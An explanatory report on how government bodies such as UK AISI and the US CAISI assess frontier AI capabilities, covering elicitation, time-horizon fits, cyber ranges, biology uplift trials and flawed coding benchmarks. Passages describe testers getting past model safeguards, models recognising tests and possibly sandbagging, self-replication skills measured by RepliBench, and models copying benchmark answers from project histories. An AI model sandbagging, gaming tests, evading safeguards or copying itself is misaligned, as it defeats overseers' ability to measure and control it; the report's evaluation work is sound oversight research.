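# How well governments can assess frontier AI, and how far their estimates lag behind it

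## Which government bodies assess frontier AI, and what do they try to find out?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Examples in late 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The private companies that make these models know the most about them, but governments still have to make decisions about them, such as whether to warn hospitals and power companies about a new hacking tool or whether an existing rule still fits. Officials base those decisions on estimates of what the systems can do and how widely people use them. Since 2023, governments have set up specialised bodies to produce such estimates, and older agencies now produce them too.

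Official estimates tend to lag behind the technology. Assessment lag is the time between a model first having a capability and decision-makers receiving an official finding about it. The capability gap is the difference between the official estimate of what the best systems can do and what they can do when someone uses that estimate. A finding only a few weeks old can be badly wrong if a much stronger model has come out since, while a year-old finding can be nearly right where progress has been slow.

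### What officials ask

Officials want to know what the best systems can do, how widely people use them, and how fast both are changing. Public debate often treats these as one question, although answering each requires different evidence.

For security purposes, capability means what a system can do when competent people run it with good tools and enough computing time. Most users never get close to that limit. Diffusion is how widely, how often and for what purposes people use AI. An intelligence agency worries about a model that may be able to break into corporate networks, even if only a few hundred people can log into it. A labour ministry is more concerned with a much weaker chatbot that people use in offices across the country.

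The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has studied both what AI models can do and how people use them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that by mid-2025 the best models succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person at least an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The institute also surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

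The faster AI capabilities improve, the sooner an estimate of them goes out of date. In the same report, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling at least every eight months or so. If the doubling time is $D$ and an estimate is $L$ months old, the best current systems can handle tasks about $2^{L/D}$ times as long as estimated. For a year-old estimate, that factor is about 2.8 with an eight-month doubling time and 8 with a four-month doubling time. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the doubling had become faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends, so officials can be wrong about the rate of improvement as well as the current level of capability.

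### Who does the assessing

The bodies differ most in whether they run tests themselves and whether they can make a developer cooperate.

UK AISI runs tests and depends on developers' goodwill. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems for abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and for the skills a model would need to escape human control. Its American counterpart is in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with its main tasks largely unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term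 for ordinary AI. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the Commerce Department's 2025 task list included unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities and assessments of foreign models.

Security agencies have since become involved in classified assessment. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created the category of "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber abilities meet a classified threshold. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, leads the work on the classified benchmarks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury leads on a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities and on a voluntary scheme for companies to disclose their models, with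 support from NIST and other agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency looks after the defences of civilian federal networks. The Congressional Research Service also observed that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do technical jobs such as building the benchmarks.

CAISI was the main federal body testing models before release, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, from June 2026. The article reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, and that some officials thought the White House had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In Britain, the equivalent security agency, the National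 Cyber Security Centre, works alongside UK AISI.

The EU's AI Act lets the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, demand information from developers of general-purpose models. Some American states have narrower powers. For example, a 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency-services office.

Sector regulators, such as those for medicines or banking, mostly start from somebody else's tests. A medicines regulator examining a diagnostic product has little reason to measure what a hacker could do with the underlying language model. The UK government has made this a policy, and its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes regulators as concentrating on how people use AI in real settings. Car safety works differently. The Associated Press pointed out that staff at the US road-safety agency crash cars into walls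 themselves, publish the results and use them to set standards. No comparable routine exists for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that even booking a flight has no standard safety test, and that checking only whether the right flight was booked can miss a serious mistake along the way.

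Statistical offices such as the UK's Office for National Statistics and the US Census Bureau track how widely AI is used by asking samples of businesses whether they use it. Public audit offices, such as the US Government Accountability Office, examine how government departments use AI. Private auditors may also become important, because the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 include independent external audits, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

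Japan and South Korea followed the British model. Japan set up an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea opened one that November inside a state electronics research institute. In China, by contrast, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires companies to file a security assessment before they offer certain generative AI services to the public. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese universities and research institutes, has represented the country among the foreign institutes since 2025.

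### Where the information comes from

No body relies on a single source, and the sources fail in different ways.

- A government's own tests give it the most direct evidence about capability, but they take time and, for an unreleased model, the developer's cooperation.
- Developers' reports can come earliest, because the developer is the first to run the model. The developer also has a commercial interest in the result.
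- Independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR supply both findings and methods. UK AISI borrowed METR's way of measuring task length for its eight-month estimate. Companies can limit these evaluators' access, or drop them.
- Computing-power figures are available before anyone can test a model, since more computing power in training tends to go with more capability. In its first year UK AISI used this relationship to help pick which systems to test, while admitting in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the method could miss other dangerous ones.
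- Surveys and usage data are the main evidence on diffusion. Besides its surveys of the public, UK AISI has studied 177,000 tools that AI agents can call on, to see what work people give to agents.
- Incident reports show what systems do outside a planned test, and so they can reveal abilities or behaviour that the testers missed. They arrive after the event. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to make recommendations, has the job of reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks.
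- Intelligence agencies can look at foreign laboratories that would never let a Western government test an unreleased model. Outsiders can seldom check what the agencies conclude.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that the law should require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and should protect employees who speak out. The paper also acknowledges that benchmarks often fail to capture important abilities. Compulsory reporting would give governments the developers' numbers sooner but would not improve the quality of those numbers.

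Four terms come up whenever testers explain what their numbers mean.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. A model that gets one reply to find a security flaw in a program may fail, but the same model may succeed if the tester gives it a command line, lets it run the program and picks the best of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The amount of computing allowed during the test also matters. In the institute's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the usual cap on an agent's computing, and both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress changed. A government that puts little effort into elicitation will therefore underestimate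 what an attacker can do with the same model.

A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. In a coding assistant, for example, the model writes text, and the scaffold opens the files, runs the program and passes the error message back for another try. UK AISI found that the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on a standard set of software repair tasks by almost 40% compared with a minimal scaffold.

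A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. In November 2025 UK AISI published results for a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If a developer keeps training the model after handing over a snapshot, the official result describes a model that is slightly different from, and quite possibly weaker than, the one customers get.

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro from China, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. (Strictly, an open-source model also comes with its code and training process.) Once an open-weight model is released, testers can examine it without permission, but so can anyone else, and the developer cannot take it back.

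### The pacing problem and a proposal from 2021

Lawyers worried that government was too slow to keep up with technology long before today's AI systems existed, a concern scholars call the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wrote that technology was speeding up while legislatures were gridlocked, rule-making had become more rigid and courts were very slow. As a result, he argued, some problems fall under increasingly outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight at all.

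Part of the delay is sensible. The American Academy of Actuaries, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged, Part 1*, describes an "information problem" in which regulators wait because a new technology may come to nothing, and because rules written too early are likely to be too strict or too loose. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant proposes governing AI through "soft law", or standards and guidelines without legal force, though he admits this is far from perfect. Soft law avoids the delays of passing legislation but does much less about the information problem, because whoever writes a voluntary guideline also needs to know what the systems can do.

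*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argues that governments should measure and monitor AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic. They argued that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI by occasionally consulting experts, which was too slow and haphazard. By measurement they meant gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and by monitoring they meant repeating the measurement to track changes.

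Whittlestone and Clark used face recognition as their worked example. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and in 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found large demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results in place of one-off audits. They also proposed tracking research papers, benchmark scores, spending on AI by sector and, as an early warning, which companies were using large amounts of computing power. They argued that governments should do the core of this work in-house, partly so that the public sector would have people who understood the technology. They thought the plan was most likely to fail if a government funded a "measurement body" that had no connection to the officials who make the decisions.

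In a footnote, they ruled out privileged access, so governments would examine only what any customer could buy and would not ask companies for internal information. That was reasonable for face recognition, where the systems that worried people were already on the market. But it does not let governments examine models that companies have trained but not yet released, which by 2023 were the models governments most wanted to see.

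The new institutes adopted the idea of in-house monitoring but dropped the restriction. Britain and the United States both founded theirs in November 2023, the month of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The timeline of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records that it had begun testing models before release by February 2024 and signed a joint-testing agreement with its American counterpart that April. Late in 2024 the two institutes together tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. Whittlestone and Clark had wanted governments to monitor bias, research strength and adoption across the economy, but the institutes put most of their effort into dangerous capabilities and left counting users largely to statisticians. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that for two years the institute shared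 its results mainly within government and with the companies. In 2026 the White House decided that it had something like a measurement body with no line to the decision-makers. That October it was planning to move three senior officials from CAISI, the US institute, into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

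## How does a government test what a model can do?

UK AISI has published enough about its methods for an outsider to follow one of its tests from start to finish. Its hacking tests are the easiest to follow because a computer can check most of the answers.

### From a risk to a score

Staff at the AI Security Institute start by mapping how something a model can do, such as finding flaws in code, could lead to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. They call this risk modelling, and it shapes the tests. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, for instance, the prompts should show the same inexperience. Staff have also found that a model's results can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others. For this reason, they try to cover the whole path from capability to harm.

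Next, they write tasks. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the tester hides a short piece of text (the flag) in a computer system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Scoring is simple, since the model either returns the right text or doesn't.

Each task also needs a length, meaning the time a skilled person would take to finish it. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on over a third of its self-contained hacking tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Testers who time people must decide how experienced those people should be, whether they can use the internet, and whether to give them a reason to try hard. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks, since only six take eight hours or more and the institute has few human timings for those.

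The testers then choose a scaffold and a token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the institute, used a simple scaffold called ReAct, in which the model plans its next step, issues a command, reads the output and repeats. Tokens are the chunks of text a model processes, usually a short word or part of a longer one, and the budget covers everything the model reads and writes during an attempt. For its trend estimates, UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, to compare old and new models on equal terms. It acknowledges that this understates what the newer models can do, and in other tests it allows 50 or 100 million.

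Before the scored runs, testers do elicitation on a separate set of tasks, because tuning on the scored tasks would inflate the result.

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single attempt isn't enough. For most of the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute ran every task ten times. It calculated a success rate for each task and averaged those rates. It then worked out a standard error, which is a measure of how far the average might be off by chance:

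$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the task success rates and $n$ is the number of tasks. McFadyen and colleagues drew on a set of 71 hacking tasks. With that many tasks and an assumed standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be about five percentage points. This accounts for chance in which tasks were included, but not for the possibility that the whole set is unlike real hacking.

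Low scores can also come from faults in the test. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 records of test runs found problems such as refusals and tools that didn't work properly. A pass rate alone would not show whether a model failed because of one of these problems or because it lacked the skill.

Biology and chemistry tests are harder to mark because many questions are open-ended. Experts write a marking scheme, a second language model applies it, and the institute checks the second model's marks against human marks.

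All of this has to fit into the short period before a company releases a model, so the institute tries to write and approve its methods, and even a draft of the results report, before it receives the model. In 2024 it was piloting three levels of testing. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results were worrying, the institute would spend another one to two weeks on more tailored prompting and some probing by experts. The most intensive level, which could include experiments with human volunteers, would take several weeks.

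### Turning scores into a time horizon

Success rates on dozens of hacking puzzles are hard for an official to interpret, so UK AISI also reports a model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

To find it, the testers fit a curve. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so success falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. A logistic curve has this shape:

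$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

In this formula $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The logarithm means that going from five minutes to ten counts as the same step as going from five hours to ten. To get the 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8 and solve for $t$:

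$$\log_2 t_{80} = \log_2 h - \frac{\ln 4}{b}$$

Here is an invented example, with one task at each length and ten attempts at each task.

| Human time for the task | Successes in 10 attempts (invented) | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 | 99% |
| 16 minutes | 9 | 92% |
| 64 minutes | 5 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 1 | 8% |
| 1,024 minutes | 0 | 1% |

The best-fitting curve has $h$ = 64 minutes and $b$ of about 1.2, which gives this imaginary model a 50% time horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 29 minutes. If the model had solved the 256-minute task three times instead of once, those two extra successes in fifty attempts would raise the main number, the 50% horizon, by a third to about 85 minutes. The 80% horizon would hardly change.

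UK AISI accounts for this kind of luck by resampling. It draws tasks and runs at random from its own results, recalculates the horizon, and repeats this 1,000 times. The spread of the answers gives the error band. UK AISI also tested whether its estimate of the doubling time, then 4.7 months, depended on any one model. Leaving out a single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, depending on which model was left out.

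The method only works if models fail some of the tasks. By May 2026, even with the 2.5-million-token cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The longest task took a person 12 hours, so the results showed almost nothing about the task length at which either model's success rate would start to drop. The institute said that without the cap it could not calculate a horizon at all.

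In later work, the AI Security Institute used a penalised version of the fit, which can give a finite answer even when a model rarely fails. The institute estimated the best models' 80% horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The second estimate is longer than any task in the set in May. Unless the institute has since added longer tasks, that estimate comes from extending the curve beyond the data and is much less certain than the first. METR (2026) notes more generally that many comparisons with human ability stop being useful once models get very good.

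A 14-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model can do any 14 hours of a security expert's work. The tasks are self-contained, have definite answers, and cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. Models also fail at some things that people do quickly.

### What the *Frontier AI Trends Report* found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results without naming models or companies, so readers can see the general trend but not the results for a particular product.

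The AI Security Institute sorted cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice-level tasks need one to three years in the profession. The best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of these in late 2023 and on about half two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which typically need ten years or more. These tests measure individual skills, but a real intruder has to use many of them in sequence. The institute had begun testing that in a cyber range, a network of computers that imitates a target. In one range, models increasingly got through the easiest of the first three stages but seldom managed the other two.

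In biology and chemistry, it used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Models overtook people with PhDs on the biology questions in early 2024 and on the chemistry questions later that year. By 2025 the best biology score was about 61%, which is 60% higher than the 38% that experts averaged on this deliberately hard test. On questions about why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong, the best models scored roughly 83%, almost 90% higher than the expert baseline of 44%.

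Exam results of this kind show what a model knows, but not whether a person could use that knowledge in a laboratory. The institute studied that question in several ways. It asked models to write laboratory protocols, or step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and marked them out of ten. A mark below five meant that an essential part was missing. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024. The institute then had some of the procedures carried out in a real laboratory to check that the marks were valid.

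The institute also ran an experiment in which non-experts tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model's help had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), that would mean about 54% of the AI group did, rather than the 94% that 4.7 times the probability would give. The experiment is stronger evidence about misuse than any exam, because it measures how much the AI helps the sort of person the risk model describes. But it only tested writing a protocol, and following one also takes equipment, materials and practice. The institute mentioned internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory work with a model's help, but it gave no figures for them.

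To test autonomy, the AI Security Institute used RepliBench alongside its software tasks. RepliBench tests skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. Those two did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. Averaging scores across separate stages can make a model look closer to copying itself than it is, because in a real attempt it would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing.

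### "The Last Ones"

Four months after the *Frontier AI Trends Report* described models struggling with multi-stage attacks, a model completed a simulated attack from start to finish on a cyber range called "The Last Ones". The range imitates a corporate network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the entire network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

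UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports giving Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model finished three and averaged 22 steps. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Counting steps was useful because it let officials see models getting closer to a complete attack. If only complete attacks had counted, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero. The institute had argued for this kind of partial credit in 2024. But completing 16 of the 32 steps doesn't necessarily mean doing half of an expert's work, since the steps aren't equally hard.

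In May the institute published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.

Taken alone, the jump from three to six successes is weak evidence of improvement, because ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about the true success rate. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and about 26% to 88% for six, so the two ranges overlap heavily. If the checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

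The newer checkpoint also did better on UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. It completed the range in three of ten attempts, while the April checkpoint could not complete it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April version, which went to participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of the model.

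More attempts would make the estimate more precise, but testers would need about 80 to estimate a success rate of around 30% to within ten percentage points. At 100 million tokens each, that could take 8 billion tokens for one model on one range. UK AISI has since released a tool called optstop, which keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

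For some decisions, the exact success rate hardly matters. One completed attack proves that a model can carry it out, and an attacker may be able to try again. At a success rate of 7%, the bottom of the April interval, someone making ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. At 30%, the chance would be about 97%. A government deciding whether to warn companies about their defences could have acted on the April result without waiting for a better estimate.

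Failures are harder to interpret. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 25%. A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. When Mythos Preview failed at "Cooling Tower" in April, it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, and the institute warned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment.

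A larger problem is that "The Last Ones" may not closely resemble a real company's network. It is small, the attacker already has access at the start, and nobody is defending it. The test also doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had network access, but would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones.

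The missing alarms probably matter a good deal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an independent study with its own set of ranges, included defences on some of the target machines. The models it tested sometimes altered their attack code to get past these defences, but they also left warning signals, had trouble with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and varied widely from run to run. In a defended network, the repeated attempts in the calculation above would not be independent, because the first failure might alert the security team. UK AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges, which would let it measure the effect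 of these defences directly.

### Tests that developers haven't seen

A model can do well on a test because it saw the questions during training. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which can include well-known test questions and their answers. To guard against this, testers usually use a held-out test, whose questions they keep private. They have another reason to keep questions about dangerous subjects private, because the questions themselves might help someone do harm.

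In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first test from its partnership with CAISSI, the US institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising substances. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are dual-use, meaning the answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked where to begin.

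Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale also checked whether the models identified risky questions and whether they still answered them. They usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

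DualChem therefore measures two different things, knowledge and willingness to answer. A developer could make its model refuse more of these questions without reducing its knowledge of chemistry, and someone who got around the refusals would still have access to that knowledge. Sehwag said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. Accuracy on a set of questions is only indirect evidence of that, since a novice also has to know what to ask and be able to use the answer. An experiment like UK AISI's with the virus protocols would measure that gain more directly.

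Keeping a test private is also awkward. Testers who reach a model through its developer's servers have to send their questions to the company they want to hide them from. UK AISI has asked developers to guarantee that they won't log its tests. Privacy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find, because outside chemists can't check the questions or the official answers.

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, tests models differently in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which its Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched in July 2026. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes AITE as a voluntary programme with an isolated environment for testing. An organisation contributes a task and data for it that no developer has seen. Developers submit models, and NIST scores them all in the same way. It plans to publish the results with the models'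 names and the uncertainty in each score.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists three initial tasks, in which models analyse images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. A hospital or police force could learn more from a test on data like its own than from a general exam. But a good score would apply only to that task and that kind of data, and would not show what the model could do for an attacker, such as help with hacking or chemical weapons.

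AITE was also very small when it opened, with three tests and results from one model. NIST (2026) expects to have hundreds of tests eventually, but will accept only a very limited number of new tests and models in the first phase. It will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. Since developers choose whether to take part, the strongest model on NIST's leaderboard may not be the strongest one available.

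## Why do test results understate or overstate a model's abilities?

Two competent teams can test the same model and get very different scores. Some causes of error make a score too low, others make it too high, and several can affect the same test.

### Weak elicitation

If testers stop a model before it finishes a task, they record a failure even though the model might have succeeded with more time. To measure how much this matters, McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five tests unrelated to hacking. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right.

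| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
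| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains are very uncertain, and the FrontierMath one is based on only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. That rule is more realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, than for medical questions, where someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of five replies to keep.

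On the institute's 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. Tests with a fixed token limit can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's.

A poor scaffold has a similar effect. Staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised one needed. These were development tasks, so the gain may not carry over fully to others. The institute says it may be underestimating the limit of what models can do, especially for attackers. It often can't fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen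 examples), and it doesn't always build a specialised scaffold or use as much computing power as would help. Testers who have a model for only a few days can do even less of this.

Safeguards can also lower a score. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add monitoring that blocks some answers. If testers leave these safeguards on and count refusals as failures, they will underestimate what someone could do with the model after getting past them. The institute has found ways past the safeguards in every system it has tested, and the answers it obtained were about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. For biological misuse, getting past the safeguards took an expert 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

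### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often recognise tests, and provide a tool for measuring how reliably they do so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of six open-weight models and found that all six distinguished tests from ordinary use.

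Recognising a test lowers a model's score only if the model then holds back, which is called sandbagging. The AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no case in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform. If the monitor missed nothing and the records were independent, that result would put the rate of stated intent below about 0.1%. In a few cases, models noticed the test and acted differently, and a model could hold back without writing down its intention. The institute has confirmed that models can underperform when told to, and its detection methods became less accurate when it tried them on a larger model and a more complex task.

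*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test have little effect on their behaviour. Even so, one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test. That evaluator was assessing conduct, and a model that recognises a test could look better behaved than it is. In a capability test, recognising the test would probably make a model look less able than it is, but there is little evidence so far that it has lowered real scores.

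### Two faulty coding tests

A test stops measuring improvement once the best models solve nearly everything in it, as Claude Mythos Preview did with UK AISI's longest hacking tasks. Researchers call this saturation. Faulty questions can cause it well before scores reach 100%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how a benchmark can understate a model's ability by rejecting correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests required a function with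 a particular name that was not in the description, so they rejected many correct solutions.

OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. A model that fixed every problem correctly but couldn't guess the unstated details would score about 84%, not far above the actual record. But OpenAI looked only at tasks that a model often failed, which are the most likely to have overly strict tests. The audit does not show how many of the other 362 tasks had tests that were too lenient.

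OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. It prompted one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce details of the original fix or the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the software's release history that the hidden tests required but the description left out. OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination had raised each model's score.

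In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Some tests rejected correct work, which understates a model's ability, while others accepted incomplete fixes, which overstates it. The engineers judged accepting incomplete fixes to be the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review.

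These faults may also help explain why extra tokens added so little on SWE-Bench Pro in the study by McFadyen and colleagues. More tokens won't help much if correct solutions are marked wrong for missing an unstated requirement.

Models could also look up some of the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after the coding company Cursor blocked access to those histories and restricted internet use. The figure is second-hand, but a 14-point drop would be larger than the gains from bigger token budgets in the table above.

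### From test scores to laboratory work

Even an accurate score on a sound test may not carry over to real work. The best evidence on this for biology is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of the time, without the filters that block dangerous answers.

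Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which was the study's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

This result does not show that AI was useless. If 6.6% is the true success rate without AI, the interval allows a rate with AI anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

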